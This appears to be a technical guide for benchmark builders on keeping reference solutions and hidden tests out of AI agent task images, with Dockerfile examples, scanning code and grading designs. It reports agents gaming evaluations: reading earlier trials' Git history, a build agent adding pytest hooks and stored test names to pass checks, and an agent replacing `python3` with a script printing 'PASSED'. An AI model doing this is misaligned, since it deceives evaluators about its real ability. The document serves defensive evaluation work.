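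The grader should not return everything the agent's program prints. During grading, the agent's code receives the hidden inputs, so it can print them. Pytest normally includes this output in its report when a test fails. An agent could submit a function that prints its arguments and returns the wrong result, then read the hidden inputs in the feedback.

### Files from earlier rollouts

A new container starts with only the files in the image, so it doesn't include changes an earlier agent made in its own container. But if a system reuses containers to save time, or connects several of them to the same temporary folder, package cache or build cache, an agent may find a finished `merge_spans` left by an earlier one.

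Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that, in the company's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the Git history from previous trials. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files and cached data can raise scores. Shared resources can also lower scores, for example if one trial uses up the memory that another needs.

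This is first-hand evidence that agents have used the work of earlier rollouts. But Anthropic describes the case in one sentence and doesn't give the number of tasks or the effect on the scores. No one appears to have published a count of how often such residue occurs in agent environments.

The effect could be large. Suppose eight agents attempt a task one after another, and each has a 10% chance of solving it honestly. If every agent can also copy any earlier success, the second agent has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of passing, and the eighth has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance. The average pass rate over all eight is 36% instead of 10%. The results are also no longer independent, so the usual error bars would be too narrow.

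State can also carry over within a single grading run. In another case that Shao and colleagues constructed, a grader measured the speed of a program after three warm-up runs on the same inputs. The program saved its results during the warm-up and then looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds. A fresh container would not have prevented this, because it all happened during one evaluation. The grader has to clear the saved state or change the inputs before it starts the timer.

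To check for residue between rollouts, the builder can create a marker file in each writable folder and cache during one rollout, then look for those files at the start of the next.

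## Building and cleaning the image

Builders can prevent most leftovers by ordering the work so that the reference solution never enters the image that agents receive. A removal task needs the complete project at some point, but that project doesn't have to enter the image either. Cleaning is then only a second safeguard, though it becomes the main one when the builder starts from a finished image that already contains the solved version.

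### The order of the steps

1. Keep the reference solution and the hidden tests outside the build context, where no `COPY` instruction can reach them. This fails if somebody starts the build from the folder above, or pastes part of the solution into the recipe.

2. Prepare the starting state before the build. For a task based on a past fix, the builder exports the commit before the fix. For a removal task, a script deletes the feature from a copy of the project, so no compiler or installer in the image ever processes the complete version. The copy should contain only files that Git tracks. If the builder copies a folder where the project has already run, `build/lib` and `__pycache__` come along.

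3. Install the dependencies from a list of fixed versions, which keeps out later releases of the project, then install the project itself. *PROBE* uses only versions that were available on the date of its snapshot. It also fixes the versions of the tools that build the project, because pip otherwise downloads current ones for every build.

4. Switch off bytecode writing and download caches. Both are harmless in an image that has never held the solved version, so this step only limits the damage from an earlier mistake. Python needs two settings: `PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE` for imports, and pip's `--no-compile` option for installed packages.

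5. Run any cleaning script after the last install or build step, since each of those steps can create new leftovers. Adding the agent's own software later can undo the cleaning. Tareen, in *Docker Image Hardening for AI Benchmarks*, describes appending Python, Git and the agent program to every task image. In a task like the Rust server from *Avalon-M1*, this would put back the Python interpreter that the builder had removed.

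6. Prove in a separate container that the task can be solved, then throw the container away. This fails if somebody repairs the container by hand and saves it as the new image.

7. Publish exactly the image that passed, and bring in the hidden tests only at grading. A rebuild from the same recipe may differ, so *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* certifies a particular digest instead.

Some removal tasks can't follow the second step directly, because the complete project has to run before the builder knows what to remove. FeatureBench, for example, traces function calls during the tests. The builder can run the trace in one image, keep only the resulting patch, and build a second image from the stripped source. The two images can share a dependency layer, so only the project's own installation has to run again.

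### A faulty and a corrected Dockerfile

Suppose the folder for the `intervals` task contains the complete package in `project/`, the reference solution in `solution/`, the hidden tests in `tests/`, and a script that deletes `merge_spans`. A builder might write this Dockerfile (the recipe for an image):

```
FROM python:3.13-slim
COPY . /app
WORKDIR /app/project
RUN pip install . pytest
RUN python -m pytest ../tests > /tmp/check.log
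RUN python ../remove_feature.py intervals/spans.py
RUN rm -r ../solution ../tests /tmp/check.log
```

The hidden tests pass before the removal and fail after it, so the task appears to work.

| Instruction | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| `COPY . /app` | The solution and the hidden tests in a lower layer, and the removal script in `/app` |
| `pip install . pytest` | The complete `spans.py` in `site-packages` and in `build/lib`, with bytecode, and downloads in pip's cache |
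| `python -m pytest` | Bytecode of the complete `spans.py` in the project folder |
| `remove_feature.py` | Nothing new, but it shortens only one of the three copies |
| `rm -r` | Whiteouts, which hide the deleted files without removing them |

In the corrected version, the builder first runs the removal script on their own machine and saves the result in `environment/starting/`. The 3,977-byte `spans.py` is then the only version the image builder can copy. The Dockerfile, also in `environment/`, reads:

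```
FROM python:3.13.1-slim
ARG PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1
WORKDIR /work
COPY requirements.txt /tmp/
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile -r /tmp/requirements.txt
COPY starting/ /work/
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile --no-deps -e .
```

The full version number in the first line keeps the interpreter from changing at the next rebuild. `ARG` sets the bytecode variable for the build only, so Python works normally when the agent runs it. The last line installs the package in editable mode. No clean-up follows because no step has handled the complete function.

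The builder can then check the task from outside the image:

```
docker build -t intervals-task environment/
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD/tests:/tests:ro" \
  intervals-task python -m pytest /tests
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD/tests:/tests:ro" \
  -v "$PWD/solution:/solution:ro" intervals-task \
  sh -c "sh /solution/solve.sh && python -m pytest /tests"
```

The first test run must fail and the second must pass. The `-v` option makes a folder visible in one container without adding it to the image, and `--rm` deletes the container afterwards, together with any bytecode or logs the tests wrote.

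### Ignore files, stages and mounts

A `.dockerignore` file tells Docker which files to leave out of the build context. Most builders list what to exclude, which fails as soon as somebody adds a file that the list doesn't cover. It is safer to exclude everything and then name the exceptions:

```
*
!requirements.txt
!starting
**/__pycache__
starting/build
starting/.git
```

At run time, the containers in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) mount only the public files listed in a manifest, and the agent cannot change these files. This keeps answer files out, although a mistake in the manifest could still let one in.

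A multi-stage build helps when a project needs a compiler that the agent should not have. One stage compiles the starting state, and the final stage copies only the files it needs. Copying the earlier stage's whole working folder would bring along any leftover files. A solvability check in its own stage may never run, because Docker's current image builder skips stages that the final image doesn't use.

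A temporary mount makes files available to a single `RUN` instruction without storing them in a layer, but it protects only the mounted files. If the instruction runs hidden tests from the mount and writes a log to `/tmp`, the log becomes part of the image.

A cache mount stores downloads and compiled files on the builder's machine between builds, which keeps the image small. However, a compiler cache filled from the solved version can supply that version's object files to a later build of the starting state. Builds of the solved version should therefore have their own cache.

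### When an agent builds the environment

Many teams now let an agent write the Dockerfile. Yuan and colleagues give their build agents read-only access to the repository so that they cannot alter the source code during set-up. An agent can do more harm if it also knows how the builder will judge the image.

*BOBA* accepts an environment only if all 20 reference patches pass their hidden tests in sequence. Of 397 environments, 225 passed immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired 167 more and was allowed to edit only the Dockerfile. An audit of the repaired images found several ways of faking the result:

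- hooks in pytest that changed a pass on the starting state into a failure
- names of hidden tests stored in image layers
- dependencies that behaved differently for particular hidden tests
- replacements for the `git apply` command that treated the reference patches as a special case.

The team dropped all 32 environments that the audit flagged. The stored test names are themselves a leak, and the agent put them there to pass the check. So when an agent wrote the recipe, somebody has to read it and look for anything that refers to the tests, even if the check succeeds in a clean container.

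Withholding the reference solution from the agent that builds the image prevents much of this leakage. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make tasks from recorded work by developers and their agents. Their build agent receives the project as it was before the work, the paths of the files that later changed, and any changes to the dependency lists. It does not receive the finished source code, and another agent writes the hidden tests after the environment is complete.

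Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent that writes the task descriptions for the Last Secure Code Benchmark. They keep the reference patch out of the agent's container and verify that it is absent, because in their experience "a writer that has seen the fix leaks it".

### Adding the hidden tests at grading

In several *Avalon-M1* environments, agents could at first open the folder that held the hidden tests. The team now keeps the tests out of the container until the agent submits, puts them in a folder with a random name for grading, and then removes them. This works as long as the agent cannot act during grading. If the agent can submit several times, a program it left running in the background could look for the new folder.

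In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) also grade in the agent's own container. They copy in the grading criteria only after the agent's final turn. Their grader is a language model that receives the agent's changes along with the test output, so it can detect whether the agent has tampered with the tests.

A conventional test script runs after the agent has controlled the container for hours, and it can't detect tampering outside the source code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a scripted agent that left the source code alone and replaced `python3` with a script that printed "PASSED". The agent received the full reward. In other runs, agents edited Go's cache of downloaded modules, and those edits don't appear in a list of source changes.

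Dan and colleagues now save the agent's changes as a patch, apply the patch to a fresh copy of the task image, and run the hidden tests there. *BOBA* also uses a second container and transfers only the project's Git folder to it. The hidden tests are in a layer that only root can read, and the submitted code runs without root privileges. The grader records the results in memory instead of a report file.

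Grading in a fresh container is the better default, but correct work can fail there because anything the agent installed outside the project is missing. The instructions should therefore list the folders that will be graded. In 44 runs, the hidden test patch also failed to apply because agents had edited stored test outputs that the patch changes. The grader now restores those files before applying the patch.

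It also deletes all bytecode before the tests. Some agents had set their changes aside with `git stash` and then restored them, which left behind bytecode compiled from the starting code. The size and modification time recorded in that bytecode still matched the edited source, so Python ran the old code instead of the agent's solution.

### The sweep of the Last Secure Code Benchmark

Most of Wu and colleagues' tasks come from CVE-Factory, a collection of environments in which the vulnerable project is already built, so they could not avoid leftovers just by ordering the steps correctly. They make three tasks from each vulnerability by removing a function, whole files, or a larger part of the source tree. The agent must write the missing code from a description that never mentions security.

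The removed code is the vulnerable version, so a leftover copy would help an agent pass the functional tests but lead it to reproduce the flaw. This would distort both scores the benchmark reports.

| What the sweep removes | Reason |
|---|---|
| The project's compiled programs, object files and static libraries | They contain the removed code in compiled form |
| Bookkeeping files of Libtool, a tool for building libraries | A rebuild would assume that the deleted outputs still exist |
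| Java class files and `.jar`, `.war` and `.ear` archives | They contain the original classes |
| Installed copies of the project's Python modules, with their bytecode | They contain the source or its compiled form |
| Caches of pip, npm and Maven that hold the project's own package, and Go's build cache | They can supply the original release or compiled code |
| Git history | It contains earlier versions of the files |
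| Hidden tests, the reference patch, temporary reports and revealing comments | They give away the fix or the expected behaviour |

The sweep keeps other people's code, including `node_modules`, `vendor`, third-party packages in `site-packages`, and the cache where Go stores dependency source code. The project can't be built offline without these files, and they normally contain nothing from the removed feature.

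The sweep first runs before the two test runs that validate a scenario. The functional tests must pass in both runs, while the security tests must fail on the vulnerable code and pass with the reference patch in place. If the sweep has deleted something the build needs, one of these runs fails and the scenario is dropped. If the sweep ran only after validation, the damage would appear during an agent's rollout and be blamed on the agent.

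Validation compiles the project again, once with the vulnerable code and once with the fix, so the team repeats the sweep at delivery and then flattens the image. A builder who validates only in throwaway containers doesn't need the second sweep, since nothing from those containers reaches the image.

Of the 315 scenarios that entered this stage, 267 came out with all three tasks intact. Wu and colleagues don't break down the 48 losses (15%), which include scenarios that failed for reasons other than cleaning, such as security tests that a comment could satisfy. Cleaning therefore caused at most 15% of the scenarios to fail.

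The sweep's main weakness is that it works from a list of known places and file types. It can remove every `.class` file and still miss a second checkout in a folder that isn't on the list.

### Fresh copies, one-commit repositories and rebuilt outputs

Lu and colleagues avoid having to clean the project folder by mounting a fresh copy of the repository at `/workspace` when a container starts. The image contains the tools and dependencies. The mount replaces whatever the build put in `/workspace`, so bytecode, test caches and `build/lib` cannot remain there. They also reject an image if the build left any directory in `/workspace` that the repository doesn't have, so the build agent has to install everything elsewhere, where the mount will not hide it.

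The method has two gaps. A fresh copy does not clean folders outside `/workspace`, such as `site-packages` or the home directory. These are safe only because the build agent never had the finished source, and a later release of the project could still be installed there as a dependency. Projects that place compiled extensions beside their source files also need extra work, since the mount hides those extensions. For a removal task, the builder would have to mount the stripped source and make sure the earlier installation also came from it.

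*PROBE* ends the build with a script that cleans the Git repository, leaving a single commit and no tags or links to the original. The script has to run after every install and build step so that the commit includes all their changes. Uncommitted changes can reveal how the builder made the task. In SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with artificial bugs, the bug was an uncommitted change. *Avalon-M1* reports that `git diff` showed the bug and one further command restored the correct code.

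A removal task would have the same problem if the builder committed the complete project and then deleted the feature. The builder can avoid this by deleting the feature first and then making the only commit. But a new commit doesn't delete files that Git ignores, so this script would not be enough on its own for an image that had held the solved version. PROBE can rely on it because its images never contain the fixes, which maintainers wrote after the date of the snapshot.

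According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection removes later commits and any files that could expose the reference solution from tasks based on past changes. For features that an agent has removed from a working project, the company rebuilds the compiled and generated files from the modified source, then searches the image for surviving copies of the deleted code and tests.

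Rebuilding is better than deletion alone because it gives the agent a project that is ready to use. It also replaces old outputs that the builder didn't know about, if the build writes to the same paths. The search is still needed to find copies elsewhere, such as a package in another virtual environment.

For a new removal task, the best combination is a fresh copy of the stripped source, outputs compiled from that source, and a single commit at the end. Wu and colleagues' sweep is more useful for images that someone else has built.

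### Builds that break after cleaning

The main objection to cleaning is that it can break the environment or force agents to spend time recompiling. Build tools do depend on things that look disposable, such as the Git tags that give some projects their version numbers.

Only some caches can be deleted without affecting later builds. Pip's cache holds downloads that Python no longer needs after installation. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) examined an automated builder's set-up scripts for 200 repositories and found that it cleared pip's cache in only seven. Leaving the cache in place made the images larger but didn't affect whether they worked. Projects that use Maven or Go, however, need those tools' dependency folders for every build.

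One of Wu and colleagues' Java tasks shows why it matters to keep those folders. The container had no network, and Maven's normal build command failed for every model. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 found the dependencies in Maven's folder and compiled the code directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed the failure to the network and submitted a file that didn't compile. If the sweep had emptied the whole folder, no agent could have checked its work. A better environment would also have included a build command that works offline.

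Recompiling takes less total time if the builder compiles the starting state once and stores the result in the image than if every agent compiles it. For a project that takes 20 minutes to compile, 500 agent attempts would spend about 167 hours compiling, while the builder would spend 20 minutes. The builder can sometimes keep object files from unchanged source files, but compilers may copy short functions from one file into another, so these object files may still contain code from the removed feature.

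Some projects won't compile without the missing code, so the agent has to do the first full build. The time limit should allow for this. The builder can still install the dependencies in advance. *PROBE* copies the list of JavaScript packages into the image before the source code, so Docker can reuse the installed packages when only the source changes.

None of this guarantees that a particular image works, so the builder has to test the cleaned image itself, after flattening it and with the network off.

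| Check | Required result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent's software | It starts | A missing interpreter or tool |
| Run the visible tests on the starting state | They pass | Cleaning removed something the project needs |
| Run the hidden tests on the starting state | They fail because the feature is missing | The solved version is still active, or the tests are too weak |
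| Add the reference solution and run the hidden tests | They pass | A broken build, or a dependency that only the solution needs |

A test can fail on the starting state for the wrong reason. In one *SWE-Bench Pro V2* task, the image lacked SoftHSM, a program that a test needed, so the test runner skipped the test and the grader counted it as a failure. The starting state would fail such a test, as required, but so would every correct solution. Running the reference solution exposes this fault. After their repairs, Dan and colleagues confirmed that on all 642 tasks the reference solution passed and an empty patch failed.

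Tareen checks only whether an image exists, has a working Git repository and Python, and can load the agent program. About 12% of the tasks in one evaluation failed this check. Cleaning hadn't caused the faults, but agents had been using all their allotted calls in containers that could never work. The check takes seconds, so it makes sense to run it before the tests.

Reflection requires the reference solution to its terminal tasks to earn the full reward in five runs out of five, and a do-nothing agent to earn zero in all five. Five runs have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of revealing a fault that makes the reference solution fail half the time, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of revealing one that makes it fail one time in ten.

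The reference solution also uses only some of the tools in the image. It may copy a finished file into place, while an agent has to search the code, compile it and run tests. Reflection therefore has live agents attempt each terminal task as well, and discards any that a strong model cannot solve within a set number of attempts. This can remove some hard but valid tasks along with the broken ones. A builder who wants to keep the hard tasks can first check the failed transcripts for missing programs and build errors.

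## Scanning a finished image

An image can pass its tests and still contain leftovers. A builder who receives an image from someone else may not know which steps produced it. A scan checks whether any file in the image contains the reference solution or a recognisable part of it. Unlike a sweep, it reads every file, so it can find a copy in a folder that nobody listed. Gui found that agents also search the whole file system this way.

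The scanner needs the image, the starting state, the reference solution and the hidden tests. It runs outside the image because it handles the reference solution. As a test case, suppose the task folder for the faulty `intervals` Dockerfile also held two files that `COPY . /app` put in the image: `notes.md`, where the builder had pasted part of the solution, and `draft.py`, an early version of the function with different variable names. All counts for this example are invented.

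### Listing every file without running the image

The builder can get the layers and the merged view with three commands:

```
skopeo copy docker-daemon:intervals-task:latest dir:layers
docker create --name probe intervals-task
docker export probe -o merged.tar
```

The first command saves each layer as an archive, along with the manifest and configuration. The other two create a container without starting it and save the files an agent would see. No project code runs, so Python cannot overwrite old bytecode.

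The scanner then records the path, size, hash and layer of every file. If a file is an archive, such as a Python wheel or a Java jar, the scanner opens it and lists its contents. Pagani and Ivanov also unpack archives repeatedly. In one case they found a GitHub access token inside jars that an open-source project had been distributing since January 2025. The token gave administrative access to 45 repositories.

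Many files occur more than once, so the scanner keeps a list of paths for each hash and reads the content only once. For `intervals`, the merged view has 9,140 files. The layers hold 14 more that later steps deleted or replaced, including the solution script, the hidden tests and the original `spans.py`. The scanner should also read the build history in the configuration, where a command may contain part of the solution.

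### Choosing what to search for

The lines that the reference solution adds to the starting state are the obvious search strings, but many of them are too ordinary to be useful. In `intervals`, the solution adds 30 lines: the ten lines of `merge_spans` and another 20 of small helper functions and blank lines. The scanner removes the indentation and sorts them as follows:

| Kind of line | Example | Lines |
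|---|---|---|
| Blank | | 5 |
| Shorter than 12 characters | `else:` | 4 |
| Also in the starting state or in common libraries | `return merged` | 7 |
| Distinctive | `if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:` | 14 |

To recognise ordinary lines, the builder needs a collection of common code, such as Python's standard library and a few dozen popular packages. The collection must not include the project itself. If the collection came from an image that contained a later release of `intervals`, the scanner would discard the lines it should look for.

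Function names, error messages and unusual numbers are also useful because they often survive compilation. The task description tells the agent to write a function called `merge_spans`, so finding that name in a README isn't evidence of a leftover solution. If the name appears in a compiled file, though, somebody compiled either the function or code that calls it.

The scanner can search for the inputs and expected results in the hidden tests. A short result like `[(1, 9)]` may occur in unrelated files, so the scanner should report it only if the matching input, `[(1, 4), (3, 9)]`, is in the same file. It should also ignore brackets when comparing values, because a program that saves this result as JSON will write `[[1, 9]]`.

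### Finding exact copies and near matches

The search that needs the least computation compares hashes. The scanner computes the hash of each solved file and looks it up in the file list. In the example, the solved file is the 4,812-byte `spans.py`, and the scanner finds three copies: one in `site-packages`, one in `build/lib` and one in the layer from the `COPY` step. Comparing hashes works however small the fix is, but it misses any copy that differs by even one character, such as a different line ending.

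For altered or partial copies, the scanner can compare short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. A token is a word, a number or a punctuation mark. With n = 5, the line `if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:` begins with these sequences:

```
if merged and start <
merged and start < =
and start < = merged
```

Let S be the set of sequences in the solution, without those that also occur in the starting state or in common code, and let F be the set of sequences in a file. The overlap is the share of S that the file contains:

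overlap = |S ∩ F| / |S|

A few lines of Python are enough to calculate it:

```
import re

def grams(text, n=5):
    t = re.findall(r"\w+|[^\w\s]", text)
    return {tuple(t[i:i+n]) for i in range(len(t) - n + 1)}

S = grams(added_lines) - grams(starting_state) - grams(common_code)
overlap = len(S & grams(file_text)) / len(S)
```

The 30 added lines have 224 tokens, which form 220 overlapping sequences of five. After the scanner drops repeats and ordinary sequences, 120 are left. The notes contain 38 of them, so the notes' overlap is 38/120, or 0.32.

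The formula divides by the size of S alone because a short solution may be part of a long file. Jaccard similarity, a more common measure, divides by the number of distinct sequences in the two sets combined. If the complete `spans.py` has 1,200 distinct sequences, including the solution's 120, its Jaccard similarity to the solution is 120/1,200, or 0.1, even though it contains the whole answer. Jaccard similarity works better for pieces of similar length. Pagani and Ivanov use it to group near-duplicates, with a cut-off of 0.85.

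Very small fixes need a different approach because changing one token creates at most five new sequences, some of which may be common. The Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu et al.) reports a median patch of 18 lines, so many real fixes are shorter than this example. For very small fixes, the builder can search for the whole function that contains the fix and then check each match for the changed line. The scanner will also report the starting state's own copy, which is easy to exclude.

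Some files store code in an altered form. For instance, a saved agent transcript in JSON stores each line break as a backslash and the letter n, which breaks up sequences that span more than one line. The scanner should decode JSON text before comparing it, and try common encodings such as base64. Pagani and Ivanov found a base64-encoded GitHub token in a settings file.

### Setting the threshold

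The builder has to decide how much overlap should raise an alarm. In the example, six files contain text from the solution: the three exact copies, `solve.sh`, `notes.md` and `draft.py`. The draft has an overlap of only 0.09 because it shares only the docstring, which accounts for 11 sequences, with the final version. `intervals` depends on a scheduling library that has its own function for joining time ranges. That function shares 26 sequences with the solution, an overlap of 0.22.

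| Threshold | Leftover files found, out of 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 23 |

A threshold of 0.30 looks ideal here only because the leftover files are already labelled in the table, and a builder with a new image wouldn't have those labels. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking 1,000 similar images would take about 33 hours at a threshold of 0.20 and 767 hours at 0.05.

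For a benchmark, it makes sense to start with a low threshold and check the highest-scoring matches first, because one missed copy can invalidate every result on a task, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out. Pagani and Ivanov made the same choice for leaked credentials.

Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder would make the renamed draft easy to find. It would also raise the overlap of the scheduling library, because two programs that join ranges tend to have the same structure. The replacement is more useful for long features, whose whole structure is unlikely to match by accident.

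### Bytecode and binaries

A text search would miss most of the content of a `.pyc` file, so the scanner handles these files separately. It first compares the source size recorded in each header with the size of the current source file. In the example, this finds the bytecode in the project folder but misses the bytecode in `site-packages`, where the sizes match because the complete source is still there.

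The scanner therefore also has to look inside the code objects:

```
import types

def contents(code):
    found = {code.co_name, *code.co_names, *code.co_varnames}
    for c in code.co_consts:
        if isinstance(c, types.CodeType):
            found |= contents(c)
        else:
            found.add(repr(c))
    return found
```

The function collects names and constants, including those of functions inside the module. For both bytecode files, the result includes `merge_spans`, `merged` and the full docstring. The builder can compile the starting state with the same Python version, collect its names and constants, and subtract them from this result. Any that remain came from another version of the source. For bytecode of hidden tests, the scanner searches the constants for the inputs and expected values.

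For other compiled files, most of the scan uses two standard programs. `strings` prints the readable text in a file, and `nm` lists its symbols, which are the names of functions and variables that the compiler left in. A release build often has few symbols, but error messages and format strings usually remain.

The best search terms come from compiling the starting state and the solved version outside the image and comparing their symbols and strings. For example, if the solution were in C and added the message "range ends before it starts", any library in the image containing that message would deserve a closer look, even if it had no symbols. `intervals` is pure Python, so this step finds nothing.

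### Comparing with a clean build

The previous steps find files that resemble the solution. Comparing the image with a clean one finds files that the solution changed, even if they don't resemble it.

The builder makes the clean image with the same recipe, using the starting state as the project and leaving out the solution, the hidden tests, the removal script and any loose notes. The base image and package versions have to be identical. Visible tests can replace the hidden ones so that Python still compiles the package.

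For `intervals`, eight paths in the merged view differ:

- `spans.py` in `build/lib` and in `site-packages`
- the bytecode of `spans.py` in `site-packages` and in the project folder
- `notes.md`, `draft.py` and the removal script
- `RECORD`, pip's list of installed files, which gives the size and hash of each one.

Only `RECORD` is harmless. The comparison finds the renamed draft without any threshold, although its overlap was lower than that of unrelated library code.

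Comparing raw hashes would make almost every bytecode file appear to have changed, because pip normally timestamps files when it installs them and Python copies those timestamps into the bytecode headers. The scanner should compare the decoded code instead. Logs, temporary files and anything with a date in it also need special treatment.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to send only the agent's changes to the grader. After the rollout, its system, SplitBench, compares the files in the agent's working folders with a baseline and records each changed file with a hash of its content. Its example leaves out the build cache so that compiled files from the agent's development work do not reach the grader. A leak scanner has to include the cache, because leftovers are likely there.

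Comparing the image with a clean build misses a later release of `intervals` if another package brings it in, because the release is then in both images. The overlap search would find it. The builder can combine the two methods by using a low overlap threshold, such as 0.05, for files that differ from the clean build and a high one, such as 0.50, for files that are the same in both. In the example, this finds all six text leftovers with no false alarms.

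The method also needs a recipe that still works. For an old image without one, the builder has to rely on the searches, or at least compare the image with its published base to separate the task's own files from the rest.

### Confirming a match

A builder can check a suspected solution by copying the matching code into the starting state and running the hidden tests. Credential scanners often do something similar, testing a suspected key by sending a harmless request to the service. If the hidden tests pass, the file contains a working answer. Even if they fail, the file may contain a useful part of one, so somebody has to read it.

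A confirmed match can come from a dependency rather than a mistake by the builder. Wang and colleagues, who built the AuraForge tasks, remove copies left by the project's own build or installation and leave those that belong to a dependency. Their hardest case is `requests`, a Python library for web access. Pip includes its own copy of `requests`, so any image with a recent enough pip may contain the fix for a `requests` task. The only remedy is to remove pip, which they accept if the tests don't need it.

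After each removal, they run the tests again and undo the removal if it changed the results. They exclude a task if its image still exposes the fix. In every leaky image they examined, the tests already ran the agent's code rather than the leftover copy, so the test results did not reveal the copy.

Language models can help sort large numbers of alarms. Pagani and Ivanov reduced 695,376 possible secrets with no recognisable format to 224,896 by grouping near-duplicates, then had a model judge a selection of these using the surrounding text, file path and file type. On 100 cases they had reviewed by hand, Claude Opus 5 recognised 96% of the real secrets and Kimi K3 recognised 68%.

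They then trained a small model on Claude's judgements so they could run it on their own machines without sending live credentials to another company. Task builders have the same reason to keep hidden tests and solutions away from outside services. It isn't known how well models would judge suspected solutions, where whether the code gives the answer away matters more than whether it is real.

### Why credential scanners miss solutions

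Programs such as TruffleHog, from Truffle Security, and ggshield, from GitGuardian, search container images, but they would not flag `merge_spans`.

Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, describes the company's two kinds of detector in *Fresh Secrets From The Docks*. Specific detectors look for secrets in the known formats of particular services, such as an Amazon access key that begins with "AKIA". Generic detectors look for text that appears random.

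Shannon entropy is a common measure of randomness, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each character in the text. A random string of 40 letters and digits has about 4.8 bits per character, while `merge_spans` has 3.1. Source code consists mostly of words and repeated punctuation, so an entropy detector sensitive enough to report a solution would report nearly every program in the image.

These scanners are useful when the answer has a fixed format. A builder of security tasks could add a custom pattern to TruffleHog that matches the flags agents have to find.

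Much of the remaining work doesn't depend on what the scanner is looking for, so existing tools can do it:

| Tool | What a builder can use it for |
|---|---|
| skopeo | Copying the layers and configuration without running the image |
| Dive | Seeing which build step added, changed or deleted a file |
| Syft | Listing installed packages and their versions |
| TruffleHog or ggshield | Finding real credentials, and answers with a fixed format |

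Syft lists the software in an image, which makes it a quick way to find a second installation or a later release of the project. It relies mainly on the records that package managers leave, so it can miss copies bundled inside other packages.

Pagani and Ivanov identify each layer by its digest, so they download and scan it only once. A builder scanning for solutions can likewise store the token sequences of each shared layer and compare them with every task's solution, instead of unpacking the same base image 1,000 times.

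### What text search misses

The draft shows that a search for exact sequences can miss a solution whose names have been changed. Minified JavaScript is harder to detect because minifiers also remove comments and rearrange expressions. If the solution has no error messages or other text constants, the search may have nothing left to match.

The scheduling library in the example was a false alarm in the sense that nobody left it there by mistake, but an agent could still call its function or copy it. If the task is meant to test whether an agent can write this algorithm, the builder should run the hidden tests against the library's function and decide whether the library can stay. A text search is not enough to decide this, because a different implementation of the same function may share no text with the reference solution.

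The search can't find an encrypted solution unless the scanner has the key. The scanner can use the randomness measure to list large files that look random and don't have a known format, and the builder can find out what they are. An answer that a program generates from a seed isn't stored anywhere, so the scanner has to look for the generator instead. If the builder still has the original generator, searching for its function names or distinctive lines is usually enough.

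Finally, an installed program, like the newer copy of jq described earlier, can reveal the right behaviour without containing readable source. Syft usually lists such a program with its version, which the builder can compare with the date of the fix. A program copied into the image by hand may have no package record, so the builder should also list executable files that don't belong to any package.

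### Published scanners and their results

Few teams describe how they scan for leftover solutions, and there appears to be no benchmark that measures how many leaks such scanners find.

The published method closest to the one above is Wang and colleagues' check on AuraForge images. For each file they removed code from, they regenerate the original content and compare it with every file in the image, "which finds copies nobody named". They don't report how many images contained such a copy or how many copies the check missed.

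*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents for business tasks, reports the only alarm count. A search for matching strings in a snapshot of the file system, the models' transcripts and the event log produced 348 hits, and reviewers found no real leak among them. The count shows how many false alarms a simple string search can raise, but not how well it detects real leaks, because there was no known leak to find.

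*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, an audit tool that has a coding agent inspect a benchmark's code for eight kinds of flaw, including "answers shipped with the test", and then write a working exploit. The tool reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. In one case, a public repository contained all 5,000 questions of a network-management benchmark with their answers.

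BenchJack works mainly from the source code and the build recipe. It could flag the `COPY . /app` line in the `intervals` Dockerfile, but it has no step that opens every file in a finished image, so it could easily miss a copy that an installer made. Its static search tools come with a warning that false negatives "are certain". The 219 flaws cover all eight kinds, and the study doesn't measure what share of leaked answers the tool finds.

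*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks submissions instead of images. It starts with 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. An agent wrote further tests based on the task descriptions, and the study kept only those that the reference solution passed. In total, 1,545 submissions (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests in a way that a second agent confirmed as a real violation.

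TestJack can't detect an agent that copies the reference solution, because the copy will pass every test the tool keeps. It can expose an agent that used leaked test results. If a submission returns `[(1, 9)]` because that value appeared in a log, it will fail a test with other ranges. A builder could use TestJack alongside an image scan, since the two catch different effects of a leak.

Without a benchmark, builders have to measure their own scanners. They can plant known leftovers in a copy of a clean image, such as a complete source file, bytecode, a renamed draft, a page of notes, or a jar inside another archive. Wu and colleagues already create files that could also be used this way. They paste every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment, to catch tests that only check for certain text. The program behaves as before, but a scanner should report the file because it contains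 the whole fix.

If a scanner finds all 20 planted leftovers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95% confidence). That figure applies only to leftovers like the planted ones, so the builder should add each new kind of leak that an agent or reviewer finds to the planted set, and rerun the scanner on it after every change.

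## Auditing with agents and transcripts

A scanner compares files with a solution it already has, so it can miss an answer in a form that nobody expected. Suppose the builder of the `intervals` task packed the solved project into a password-protected archive under `/opt` and wrote the password in a settings file. A scanner could only list the archive as unreadable, but an agent could find the password and unpack `spans.py`.

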